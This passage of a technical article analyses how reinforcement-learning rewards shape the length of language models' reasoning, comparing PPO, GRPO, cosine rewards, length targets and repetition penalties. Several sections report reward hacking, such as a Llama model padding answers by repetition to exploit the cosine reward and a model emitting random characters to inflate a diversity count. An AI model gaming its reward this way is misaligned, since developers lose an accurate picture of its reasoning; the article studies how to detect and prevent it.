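The argument depends heavily on the averaging, because without the division by T, the total is about 20R at any length and the preference disappears. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in the open-source PPO code, so the two explanations overlap more than they first appear to. The theorem also doesn't cover a reward of exactly 0 for wrong answers, and R shrinks as the value network learns to expect failure. Training changes token probabilities and doesn't choose a length directly, so a lower loss for long responses doesn't necessarily make the model write them.

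The paper also shows that when a response has a negative advantage under GRPO, lowering the probability of the token that ended it reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. This holds however the code averages the loss, although the update also makes the response's other tokens less likely.

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt that ended in a wrong boxed answer earned −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. They treat this as direct evidence that reducing the loss makes responses longer, but the code divides by response length when computing the loss, so the loss would fall whatever made the responses longer.

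On the same kind of problem, GRPO instead shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. When every attempt fails, there is no outcome signal, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. Failures therefore lengthen responses under GRPO only when some other attempts at the same problem succeed.

On problems that the model sometimes solved, both algorithms shortened its responses. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%, and accuracy rose while length fell on all three. This fits their view that problem difficulty determines whether responses get longer or shorter, although four problems is a tiny training set. It also means that a developer can sometimes lengthen or shorten reasoning by changing the training problems without changing the reward.

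Researchers disagree about which value of λ to use. Setting it to 1 removes the formula's dependence on length, but Fatemi and colleagues warn that errors in the value network then build up over long responses. However, when DeepSeek tested a 16-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and nearly matched it at λ = 1.

### When reasoning outgrows the token limit

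Reasoning can grow so long during training that accuracy falls. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained both with PPO and an outcome reward in a 16,000-token context window. Both models' reasoning grew until it reached the limit. Accuracy then fell, at some points almost to zero, because so many rollouts ended without an answer.

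The share of rollouts that overran the window eventually levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the window acts as a hidden penalty on length. A rollout cut off by the window has no final answer and gets a reward of 0, even if its reasoning was sound. If other attempts at the same problem succeed, normalisation turns that 0 into a negative advantage.

Suppose a model can reason briefly or thoroughly. Brief reasoning always finishes and is right 60% of the time. Thorough reasoning is right 70% of the time when it finishes, but the length limit cuts off a fifth of its attempts, so its average reward is only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An outcome reward will therefore favour brief reasoning. With a higher limit, thorough reasoning could earn 0.70, and training would favour it instead. Short reasoning under a tight limit may therefore be an effect of the limit.

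In some training runs, response length levels off well below the limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that Light-R1's responses settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000. DAPO's settled at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000.

Yeo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first showing it long examples. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but its outputs shortened at first, then grew back without exceeding their original length. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" did not become more common. As the outputs lengthened again, the model's token probabilities moved back toward those of the original model. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from that model caused the outputs to lengthen again, in which case the recovery wasn't a sign of new reasoning ability.

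The starting model probably mattered more than the averaging bias here. Yeo and colleagues used OpenRLHF, one of the five PPO implementations that divide by length, yet reasoning overran the limit only in the models that had learned from long examples. In the model that hadn't, reasoning stayed within its original length. However, the direct run also used different problems and a limit of only 4,096 tokens.

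Responses sometimes get shorter during training and never lengthen again. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median response length of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training even when the rewards contained no errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO on questions about audio recordings ended up writing almost nothing before its answer.

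### Getting longer reasoning without a length reward

If the length limit is keeping reasoning short, developers can raise it. Many do this in stages, because long rollouts account for most of the cost of training, which makes it expensive to start with a high limit.

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, with a reward that depended only on the answer. They started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the page for a later model, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 33%, 38% and 43% after the three stages.

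DeepScaleR's page, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, gives a starting accuracy of 22.9%, whereas Luo and colleagues report 28.8% for the untrained model. The most likely reason is that the 8,000-token limit cut off some answers the model would otherwise have got right. If so, part of the first stage's gain came from learning to finish within the limit.

The whole run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours. Luo and colleagues estimate that copying DeepSeek's setup would have taken at least 70,000 for a model of this size. Staging explains only part of the difference, since DeepScaleR started from a model that could already reason and the estimate assumes about 8,000 training steps.

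He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested staging more carefully on models of the same family. They found that staging saved a lot of computation early on without holding back later progress. They also tried ignoring the rollouts that the limit had cut off, which removes the hidden penalty. This didn't improve results at a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the penalty made the models use fewer tokens, so the team kept it. The developers of DeepCoder did ignore such rollouts, and they credit this with allowing a model trained at 32,000 tokens to work at 64,000. The choice may therefore matter more for developers who want a model to work beyond its training limit.

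*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a more gradual schedule, in which the output limit rose from 40,000 tokens to 48,000, 56,000, 64,000, 72,000 and then 80,000. The developers raised the limit when the longest 1% of outputs approached it and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, had settled. They also removed problems that the model already solved easily.

Correcting GRPO's length bias can cause problems when responses are very long. Late in each training stage, the ends of MiniMax-M1's outputs became garbled. Wrong responses were growing much faster than correct ones and reaching the length limit first. MiniMax's loss weighted every token equally, as Dr. GRPO does to correct this bias, so a long wrong response had a large total effect, much of it on late tokens that few correct responses reached. The developers partly restored equal weighting of responses and stopped generation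 after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99, a sign of repetition.

Forced continuation requires no training. When the model writes the marker that ends its chain of thought, the software removes the marker, appends a word such as "Wait", and lets the model continue. A developer can repeat this several times, and if accuracy rises, the model has been stopping too soon.

The word "wait" has no special effect, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 25 points on MATH-500 in the direct run without using it any more often. Adding it after every answer can also lead the model to abandon correct answers, so the developer should count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. *SmartSwitch* applies the same approach more selectively, resuming only abandoned ideas that a second model rates as promising.

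### Telling useful growth from an artefact

The easiest way to see where length is growing is to plot correct and wrong responses separately. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), correct responses from a 4-billion-parameter model stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones climbed to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. A single average would have hidden that most of the growth was in wrong responses. That run also used guidance from a teacher model and a length penalty on correct responses only, so it didn't test the effect of an outcome reward alone.

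Wrong answers can also be longer because the problems are harder, so the developer should track response length throughout training on a fixed set of problems that the model solves only some of the time. If correct responses to those problems are longer than wrong ones, the outcome reward favours longer responses. If the wrong ones are longer and average length still rises, the loss function is a more likely cause.

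The developer should next check whether the training code divides by the length of each response. If it does, a short second run with a constant divisor will show how much that matters. If the growth in length disappears in that run while accuracy stays the same, it was an artefact of the division. The developer should also compare response lengths with those from before training, since a rise that follows an early dip, as in the direct run by Yeo and colleagues, may only return responses to their original length.

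A more demanding check is to make the trained model answer after the number of tokens it used before its responses grew longer. If accuracy on new problems hardly changes, the extra text was contributing little. A drop is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to reason at length may just be unprepared to stop early.

A deliberation reward is worth trying when the loss treats long and short responses evenly, few rollouts reach the length limit, and the model still gives hasty answers to problems that need several steps. Gai and colleagues' Countdown model, which stopped writing out its reasoning, is an example. If responses get shorter while accuracy on hard problems keeps rising, the model is probably becoming more efficient, and a reward for longer reasoning would work against that.

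## Penalising short wrong answers without paying for padding

Heavier penalties for wrong answers may discourage a model from answering multi-step problems too hastily, depending on what it can do instead of answering. A penalty that shrinks as the answer gets longer encourages further reasoning, but it also encourages padding when there is nothing left to work out.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

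Suppose that a right answer pays r, a wrong one costs c, and not answering pays nothing. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering pays pr − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than zero when

p > c / (r + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. It is 1/2 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (c = r), so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It rises to 3/4 when c = 3r. With no penalty it is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

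A model that is still reasoning can also think for longer. If thinking on would pay V on average, answering now is better only when

p > (c + V) / (r + c)

Let r = c = 1, and suppose a model is 60% likely to be right. Answering now has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If another 2,000 tokens would raise the model's chances to 80%, the expected reward from continuing, V, is 0.6. The break-even confidence for answering now rises to 1.6/2 = 80%, so the model should continue. If the extra tokens wouldn't change its chances, V is 0.2, the same as the expected reward for answering now. Any reward for length itself adds to V, which causes padding.

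Under GRPO, a larger penalty often has no effect. In the earlier example of eight rollouts with two correct, rewards of 1 and 0 gave advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. With rewards of +1 and −3, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the advantages are the same. Normalisation removes c whenever every rollout is either right or wrong and the reward depends on nothing else. The penalty matters only if the model has another option, such as declining to answer, or if some wrong answers are penalised more than others.

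### Letting a model decline to answer

A developer can let the model answer "I don't know" and give that response a reward of 0. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, four are wrong and two decline to answer. If a right answer gets a reward of r = 1 and a wrong one a penalty of c = 1, the right answers get an advantage of +1.51, the wrong ones −0.90 and the refusals +0.30. Raising c to 3 increases the refusals' advantage to +0.70. A refusal gets a positive advantage exactly when the share of right answers among the rollouts that do answer is below the break-even confidence. Here that share is two in six, or 33%, and the break-even confidence is 50% with c = 1 and 75% with c = 3.

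Penalising wrong answers discourages guessing, but it doesn't reward deliberation. A model that fails most problems at the start of training can raise its reward quickly by declining them all. Once every rollout in a group declines, the model learns nothing more from that problem. A high penalty is therefore risky on hard problems unless further thinking already earns more reward than declining.

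Many rewards penalise wrong answers without letting the model decline to answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match a ground-level panorama to one of several satellite images, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for a wrong one. Random guesses are right 20% of the time, so their average reward is −0.6. If the model could decline for a reward of 0, it should answer only when it was more than 50% sure. Since it has to choose, the −1 mainly gives correctness more weight relative to the reward's other terms, which cover format, length and repetition.

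In their direct run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yeo and colleagues instead penalised a missing answer more than a wrong one. A right answer earned +1, a wrong one −0.5 and no answer −1. Putting V = −1 into the formula gives a break-even confidence of −0.5/1.5, which is below zero, so any guess beats giving no answer. This is a sensible way to teach a model to finish, but it does nothing to discourage hasty guesses.

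### What happened when stopping became cheaper

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the break-even confidence directly in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*. They trained BAGEL, a model that both reads and draws images, to correct its own pictures. Given a request such as "three kites", the model draws an image, writes a critique, and then either edits the image or declares the work done. It can make up to three edits. During training, an automatic checker scores every image.

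Their main reward subtracts 0.5 when the model declares an incorrect image done, and adds nothing beyond the image's own score when it declares a correct one done. With r = 0 and c = 0.5, the break-even confidence is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0, so a model that is at all unsure should keep editing. For comparison, they added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one that was already correct. They report a break-even confidence of 0.5 for this version, but that seems to leave out the editing penalty. Including it would lower the break-even confidence below 0.5, whatever the size of the bonus.

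Both runs used the same starting model, prompts and random seed. After 500 updates, the model trained with the main reward scored 82% on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 image requests, and the model trained with the bonus scored 79%. The model trained with the bonus failed 116 requests, and in 112 of them it had marked an incorrect image as done.

This is good evidence that a lower break-even confidence makes a model stop sooner, but weaker evidence about where to set that confidence, because the three-point difference comes from a single seed and the two changes were made at the same time. Some of the 112 images might also have stayed wrong after three edits.

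The model didn't learn when to stop from the main reward, either, and always made all three edits. After 1,000 updates, it repaired 64.9% of the initially wrong images but spoiled 8.8% of the initially correct ones. In one case, the first image correctly showed four giraffes, but the model counted three and made an edit to add another, which resulted in five. On requests for a single object, every first image was correct, but only 95% of the final ones were.

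Always continuing is practical when the maximum is three edits. A language model with room for tens of thousands of tokens would waste a lot of computation that way, so an intermediate setting would be worth testing. With a penalty of 0.5 and no deduction for editing, a bonus of about 0.17 gives a break-even confidence of 0.75, and a bonus of about 0.06 gives 0.9. A simple classifier reading BAGEL's internal activity could rank a correct image above an incorrect one about 80% of the time, so the model has some of the information it would need to use such a threshold.

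Reinforcement learning improved the model's edits as well as increasing their number. When Fan and colleagues forced the model to make three edits before any reinforcement learning, its accuracy stayed at 72%, so extra editing alone doesn't explain the gain.

### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues wanted a reward that would stop reasoning from outgrowing the token limit while still encouraging more thought on hard problems. Their cosine reward follows three rules:

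1. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.
2. A short correct answer earns more than a long correct one.
3. A short wrong answer costs more than a long wrong one.

The penalty on long correct answers belongs with the methods for preventing overthinking, which a later section covers. For a response of n tokens under a limit of L, the reward is

R(n) = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πn/L))

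where r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_L the reward at the limit. (The formula as printed in the paper swaps the two ends; this version follows the paper's definitions.) For correct answers the reward falls from +2 to +1, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. With the limit of 14,336 tokens that they used, the values are:

| Tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Break-even confidence against a payoff of zero |
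|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 | −10.00 | 83% |
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |
| 13,312 | +1.01 | −0.13 | 11% |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 | none |

The incentive to write more is strong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and further thought won't improve it. Its average reward is −3.34 if it answers at 3,584 tokens and −0.16 if it answers at 10,752, so about 7,000 tokens of padding raise its average reward by more than 3 points. Going from the shortest answer to the longest allowed lowers the reward for a correct answer by 1 point and raises the reward for a wrong one by 10. The model therefore gets a higher average reward by writing more, up to the length limit, whenever its chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%.

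Under a plain outcome reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning had outgrown the limit. With the curved reward, its reasoning length and accuracy were much more stable during training, and it did better on the test benchmarks. But Yeo and colleagues introduced the −10 penalty for reaching the limit at the same time as the curve, and that penalty alone might account for much of the stability.

After Qwen2.5-Math-7B had learned to imitate long examples, training it with the cosine reward and a repetition penalty raised its average over four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%. The outcome-reward run from the same starting point collapsed, so it doesn't provide a useful comparison.

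The limit also matters because it sets the scale of the curve. With the same number of training samples, a window of 8,000 tokens gave better results than one of 4,000 or 16,000. Yeo and colleagues suspect that a model needs more training before it can use a larger window.

#### Changing the payoffs

Responses became much longer when the reward for a correct answer increased with length, from 0 at zero tokens to 10 at the limit, and wrong answers received 0 at any length. A correct answer received about 1.5 at 3,584 tokens and about 8.5 at 10,752, so padding a correct answer could increase its reward. Test performance fell somewhat because the model became less able to finish within the context window.

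Two other versions kept the penalties for wrong answers but gave larger rewards for correct ones. The reward fell with length, from +6 to +5 in one version and from +10 to +9 in the other. Responses were longer when the reward for correct answers was smaller. Yeo and colleagues call this trained risk aversion, since the ratio of the reward to the penalty determines how confident the model must be before answering has a positive expected value. At length zero, the break-even confidence is 10/16, or 63%, with a reward of +6 and 50% with a reward of +10.

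The explanation fits the direction of the result, but the model could not get zero by declining, because it lost 10 if it never answered. Another possible reason is that the model loses more by running into the limit when a correct answer is worth more, which favours stopping earlier.

#### Results on other models

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, used a cosine reward with GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, with a limit of 3,584 tokens. They report that the reward stabilised response length, although lengths ranged from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens with it and from 2,000 to 3,500 without it. The main change seems to be that short responses became more common.

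The model scored higher with the cosine reward than without it on AIME 2024 (46.7% against 30.0%), but lower on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition (72.5% against 80.0%). Both tests are small, and the AIME scores correspond to 14 and 9 correct answers out of 30. Dang and Ngo also added an instruction to reply only in English when they introduced the cosine reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

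Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Not All Tokens Matter*, re-implementing the reward with PPO on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Compared with plain PPO, the reward cut the average response on MATH-500 from 2,771 tokens to 1,411, while accuracy fell from 81.4% to 80.2%. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, length fell from 4,146 tokens to 1,976 and accuracy rose from 32.3% to 35.1%. So a reward that penalises short wrong answers can still shorten reasoning overall if the model starts out long-winded and gets most problems right.

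### Padding by repetition

With enough training, the Llama model in Yeo and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit the cosine reward. On hard questions it lengthened its responses by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they treated as a rough measure of how often it tried a new approach. The problem was worse when training accuracy was low. This is to be expected from the payoffs, since a model gains the most from length when it is likely to be wrong.

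GRPO could make it even worse. If all eight rollouts on a problem are wrong, four with 3,584 tokens and four with 7,168, normalisation gives the shorter ones an advantage of −1 and the longer ones +1, just as it did with Lin and Xu's timing bonus. Training would then reinforce only length on the problems the model can't solve.

The remedy was a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The program checks every run of 40 consecutive tokens in the response, and if a run has appeared before, each of its tokens gets −0.05. Copying a 200-token passage word for word therefore loses 200 × 0.05 = 10 points, as much as the shortest possible wrong answer. An isolated copy of 39 tokens is not penalised, and neither is a paraphrase. Adding the penalty made responses shorter and improved results on the test benchmarks.

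#### How far back a reward should reach

Penalising the repeated tokens worked better than penalising the whole response, presumably because it identifies more precisely what went wrong. PPO allows this because it can attach a reward to any token. A token d places before the reward receives γᵈ of it, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, every earlier token receives the full reward. With γ = 0.99, a token 100 places earlier receives 37% and one 1,000 places earlier about 0.004%.

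Yeo and colleagues gave correctness and repetition separate discount factors and tried several combinations on Llama-3.1-8B. The correctness factor applies to the whole cosine reward.

| Factor for correctness | Factor for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% |
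| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% |

A low factor for repetition helps a little on MATH-500. On AIME it scores lower, 3.8% against 5.0%, but that difference is only about a third of a problem. A low factor for correctness clearly hurts performance, and at 0.99 the model performed worse than before training.

The model got worse through a form of underthinking. It changed direction more often and quickly gave up on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer. In one response it considered finding the roots of an equation, wrote that this seemed complicated, and looked for a better approach. When most of the reward goes to the last few hundred tokens before a correct answer, the early steps that made the answer possible receive almost none.

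Plain GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it doesn't have this problem, but it also can't apply a repetition penalty to only the repeated tokens.

### Paying for length only up to a target

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, propose a gentler reward called Length-Incentivized Exploration. Their argument is that models rarely sample long outputs, so training has few chances to reinforce them. At each token there is some chance that the model ends its output. If that chance is always at least ε, the probability of an output of exactly L tokens is less than

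(1 − ε)^(L − 1)

With ε = 0.001, this limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.03% for 8,000.

The inequality holds, but it may be too loose to be useful. A model's chance of stopping mid-sentence can be tiny. If ε is one in a billion, the limit for 8,000 tokens is above 99.999%, which rules out almost nothing. Whether long outputs are rare depends on the model, and many reasoning models produce them routinely.

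Wang, Yan and colleagues also argue that exploring more ideas takes more length. They measure exploration by counting the distinct 10-token sequences in a response, a count that had a correlation of more than 0.96 with length. This correlation is almost automatic, because a response can't contain more sequences than tokens and ordinary text seldom repeats ten tokens in a row. When they rewarded the count directly, it rose sharply, but the model then began to write random characters and irrelevant formatting commands, and accuracy dropped. They therefore reward length and penalise repetition separately.

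#### The formula

Each problem has its own target, which is the length of the original model's response plus a fixed increment. The length term is

−η × (target − length)

for a wrong answer shorter than the target, and 0 for every other response. With η = 0.3/9,000, a wrong answer that falls 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1. A correct answer earns 1 at any length, and a wrong answer gains nothing by going past the target.

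The redundancy penalty applies when a 10-token sequence appears more than 10 times in a response. The penalty is 0.6, although the printed equations apply that factor twice, which would make it 0.36. With either value, a correct but repetitive answer earns more than any wrong one.

When a group contains some correct answers, the length term has only a small effect on the advantages. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, three are wrong but reach the target length, and three are wrong and fall 3,000 tokens short of it. Their advantages are +1.72, −0.47 and −0.68 respectively. If all eight are wrong and half are short, the advantages become +1 for those that reach the target and −1 for the short ones. The length term therefore encourages longer answers most strongly on problems the model never solves. This is intended, but padding is also most likely on those problems.

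#### Results

Adding the method to three training algorithms changed the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base as follows. The mathematics average covers five benchmarks, and the general average covers three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Algorithm | Mathematics average | AIME 2025 | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 → 46.9 | 18.7 → 16.4 | 63.0 → 65.7 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 49.9 → 52.6 | 22.2 → 24.5 | 66.1 → 66.1 |
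| GSPO | 49.4 → 53.8 | 20.5 → 26.7 | 66.1 → 67.6 |

The mathematics averages all rose, but plain GRPO's score fell by 2.3 points on AIME 2025, one of the hardest benchmarks. That drop is less than one problem out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts. Still, anyone who uses plain GRPO shouldn't expect the 6.2-point gain that came with GSPO.

Weaker models gained more. With GSPO, the mathematics average rose by 7.6 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, 4.4 on the 4-billion and 2.5 on the 8-billion. It rose by 2.0 on the version of Qwen3-4B that had already been post-trained.

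The advantage of the model trained with the length reward doesn't seem to come only from using more tokens at test time. When Wang, Yan and colleagues increased the token budget, the standard models levelled off or got worse when forced past their usual length, while the model trained with the length reward kept improving. They also ran a second training stage with a limit of 12,000 tokens instead of 8,192, which raised the average from 53.8 to 56.3. But they report no standard GSPO run with the same extra training, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from the length reward.

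Increments of 100 or 500 tokens gave steady growth, but an increment of 8,000 led the model into repetitive loops. The length term alone improved accuracy but made responses extremely long and repetitive, while the redundancy penalty alone left them short. Using both gave the best and most stable accuracy.

A strict repetition rule can also penalise good mathematics, which has to restate variables and reuse phrases. In the GRPO runs with the higher clipping limit, allowing a sequence to appear only 6 times instead of 10 lowered the average from 52.7 to 51.5. Allowing 15 appearances also lowered it. When Wang, Yan and colleagues counted shorter sequences of 6 tokens, the measure often flagged ordinary formatting commands.

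### Choosing between the two rewards

Both rewards keep every correct answer above every wrong one, but the cosine reward gives much more for length. Under it, a wrong answer that grows from 3,584 tokens to 7,168 gains 3.5 points, about half of what the model would gain by being right at that length. Under Length-Incentivized Exploration, the same answer would gain at most 0.12, compared with 1 for being right, and the gain stops at the target length. The cosine reward for a wrong answer keeps rising until just before the length limit, where the penalty jumps to 10.

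The two methods also treat correct answers differently. The cosine reward rewards long correct answers less than short ones, so it can restrain a model that already writes too much. Length-Incentivized Exploration doesn't change the reward for correct answers, which suits a model that hasn't yet learned to reason at length.

The papers used different models, algorithms and benchmarks, so their results don't show which reward is better. For a base model with short responses, the target seems the safer starting point because it limits the reward a model can get from padding. For a model that keeps overrunning its limit, the evidence for the cosine reward is stronger, provided training includes a repetition penalty.

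#### Rewarding length first and penalising it later

A developer can also change the reward during training. In BINGO, the method that Liu, Cao and colleagues propose, wrong answers first benefit from being longer and later lose by it. The switch depends on accuracy. The program fits a straight line to the accuracy of recent training batches and calls its slope k. While k is at or above a threshold, the length term for a wrong answer is

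k × (tokens / tokens in a reference response)

When k first falls below the threshold, the term becomes a penalty that grows with each further training step. The token counts include only tokens that a scoring function rates as significant, and the reward penalises the rest throughout. A cap limits the value of padding, much as a target does, because extra length can cancel part of a wrong answer's penalty but can't earn a positive reward.

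The evidence for the schedule is mixed. On the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, the schedule without the separate treatment of insignificant tokens scored 79.0% on MATH-500, below plain PPO's 81.4%. The full method scored 82.2% and used 894 tokens on average instead of 2,771. The treatment of insignificant tokens alone matched plain PPO's score with 1,734 tokens, so the schedule mainly made responses shorter.

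The early reward for length has better support. When Liu, Cao and colleagues removed it from the version that only separates significant tokens from the rest, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. It fell from 81.4% to 77.8% on MATH-500 and from 86.7% to 82.6% on GSM8K, whose problems are easier.

The reward can switch too early. Accuracy can stop rising because the model has learned all it can from the problems, or because the remaining problems need longer reasoning than the model currently produces. In the second case, the switch penalises long wrong answers just when extra length might help. Before letting the reward switch, a developer could check whether the model still solves more held-out problems when it has more tokens.

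### Signs of padding

The most useful metric is the length of wrong answers on problems the model never solves. A length reward is meant to help the model occasionally solve some of these problems. If the responses keep growing for hundreds of training steps but the number of unsolved problems doesn't fall, the model is probably padding.

The distribution of lengths can reveal more than the average. Padding should produce a cluster of wrong answers just past the target length under a reward with a target, and just below the token limit under the cosine reward. Either cluster would suggest padding, because real reasoning has no particular reason to end at those points.

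A developer can easily measure repetition by tracking the share of 10-token sequences in each response that are distinct, or the share of tokens in repeated 40-token sequences. The distinct share also fell in standard GRPO and GSPO runs as responses grew, so the right comparison is a run without the length reward at a similar response length. A lower distinct share than in that run is a reason to strengthen the repetition penalty or lower the target.

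A model can also be repetitive before any reinforcement learning. After Xu and colleagues trained their model to imitate examples of geographical reasoning, its average response grew from 205 tokens to 1,128 and contained a lot of duplicated text. Its accuracy was 23.1%, barely above chance. Reinforcement learning with length and repetition terms then shortened the average response to 379 tokens and raised accuracy to 82.4%. A length reward applied to the repetitive model could have reinforced its padding.

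Counts of apparently thoughtful behaviour can mislead. Wang, Yan and colleagues had a Claude model count instances of backtracking, which rose from 103 to 121 with their method. But longer responses have more room for backtracking, so counts per thousand tokens would be more informative. Words such as "alternatively" can also mislead. They became rarer when the Llama model padded by repetition and more common when a low discount factor made it abandon ideas too soon.

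These counts miss a model that paraphrases itself or pads its answers with varied nonsense, as the model did when its reward depended on distinct sequences. Reading a few of the longest wrong answers at each checkpoint reveals both problems.

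## Rewarding progress toward the answer instead of length

Developers can measure whether a stretch of reasoning has brought the model closer to the right answer, and reward that progress instead of length. A length reward gives the same credit to a step that solves half the problem and an equally long paragraph that restates the question, and repetition penalties catch only the most obvious padding.

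Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split chains of thought into chunks and measured how much each chunk raised the probability of the correct answer. Most chunks raised it little or not at all, and longer chains had a smaller share of useful chunks.

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on olympiad-level problems. They divided each chain at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and forced the model to answer after each segment. Accuracy rose steadily in chains of 6 to 10 segments, but stopped rising and sometimes fell in chains of 41 to 45. Problem difficulty may explain some of this difference. But taking a majority vote over several answers forced partway through the long chains did much better than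 letting them run on, so the model wasn't making good use of what it had already worked out.

### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues turned their truncation probe into a training signal called progressive confidence shaping. For each rollout, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Cut the chain of thought at six points: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
2. At each point, force ten answers and record the share that match the known correct answer. Call the six shares c₁ to c₆.
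3. Multiply the shares by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the sum by a coefficient η and subtract it from the advantage of every token in the rollout.

In symbols, the new advantage is

Ã = A − η(0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

The reward compares forced answers with the correct answer rather than with the model's own answer. The existing answer-checker can therefore do the comparison, and a wrong rollout can earn partial credit for coming close.

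With η = 1, the term has these effects:

| What happens in the rollout | Shares of right answers at the six points | Added to the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises evenly | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | +0.70 |
| Right throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Solved suddenly near the middle | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.90 |
| Solved in the first fifth | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.50 |
| Solved in the last fifth | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | +0.50 |
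| Never solved | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Solved early, then abandoned | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.40 |

The weights sum to zero, so a model that is certain of the right answer from the start gets neither a bonus nor a penalty. If two of eight rollouts are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of +1.73. The bonus for an even rise in accuracy increases this to +2.43, but training reinforces correct rollouts with or without it. The bonus matters more when all eight rollouts are correct, because training then reinforces only those with rising accuracy.

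The reward term compares the second half of the chain with the first and doesn't check whether accuracy changed smoothly in between. A sudden solution near the middle therefore earns more than a gradual rise, despite the method's name. This may be appropriate, since Scalena and colleagues found that models usually decide suddenly.

The term penalises a model that has the right answer early and then loses it, which is a form of underthinking. But it has no direct effect on a model that settles on a wrong answer at the start and rationalises it to the end, because all six shares are zero, just as they are for a model that explored carefully and failed.

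### Results in training

Gai and colleagues compared the method with plain GRPO on arithmetic, science and competition mathematics. Both Countdown settings use four numbers. The easy one has numbers up to 10 and targets up to 50, and the hard one has numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. The scores below are for a single attempt, except the AIME result, which counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds.

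| Task | Model | GRPO | With shaping | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% | 0.01 |
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% | 0.1 |
| SciQA (science questions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% | 0.5 |
| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% | 0.5 |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% | 0.5 |
| Hard competition problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% | 0.5 |
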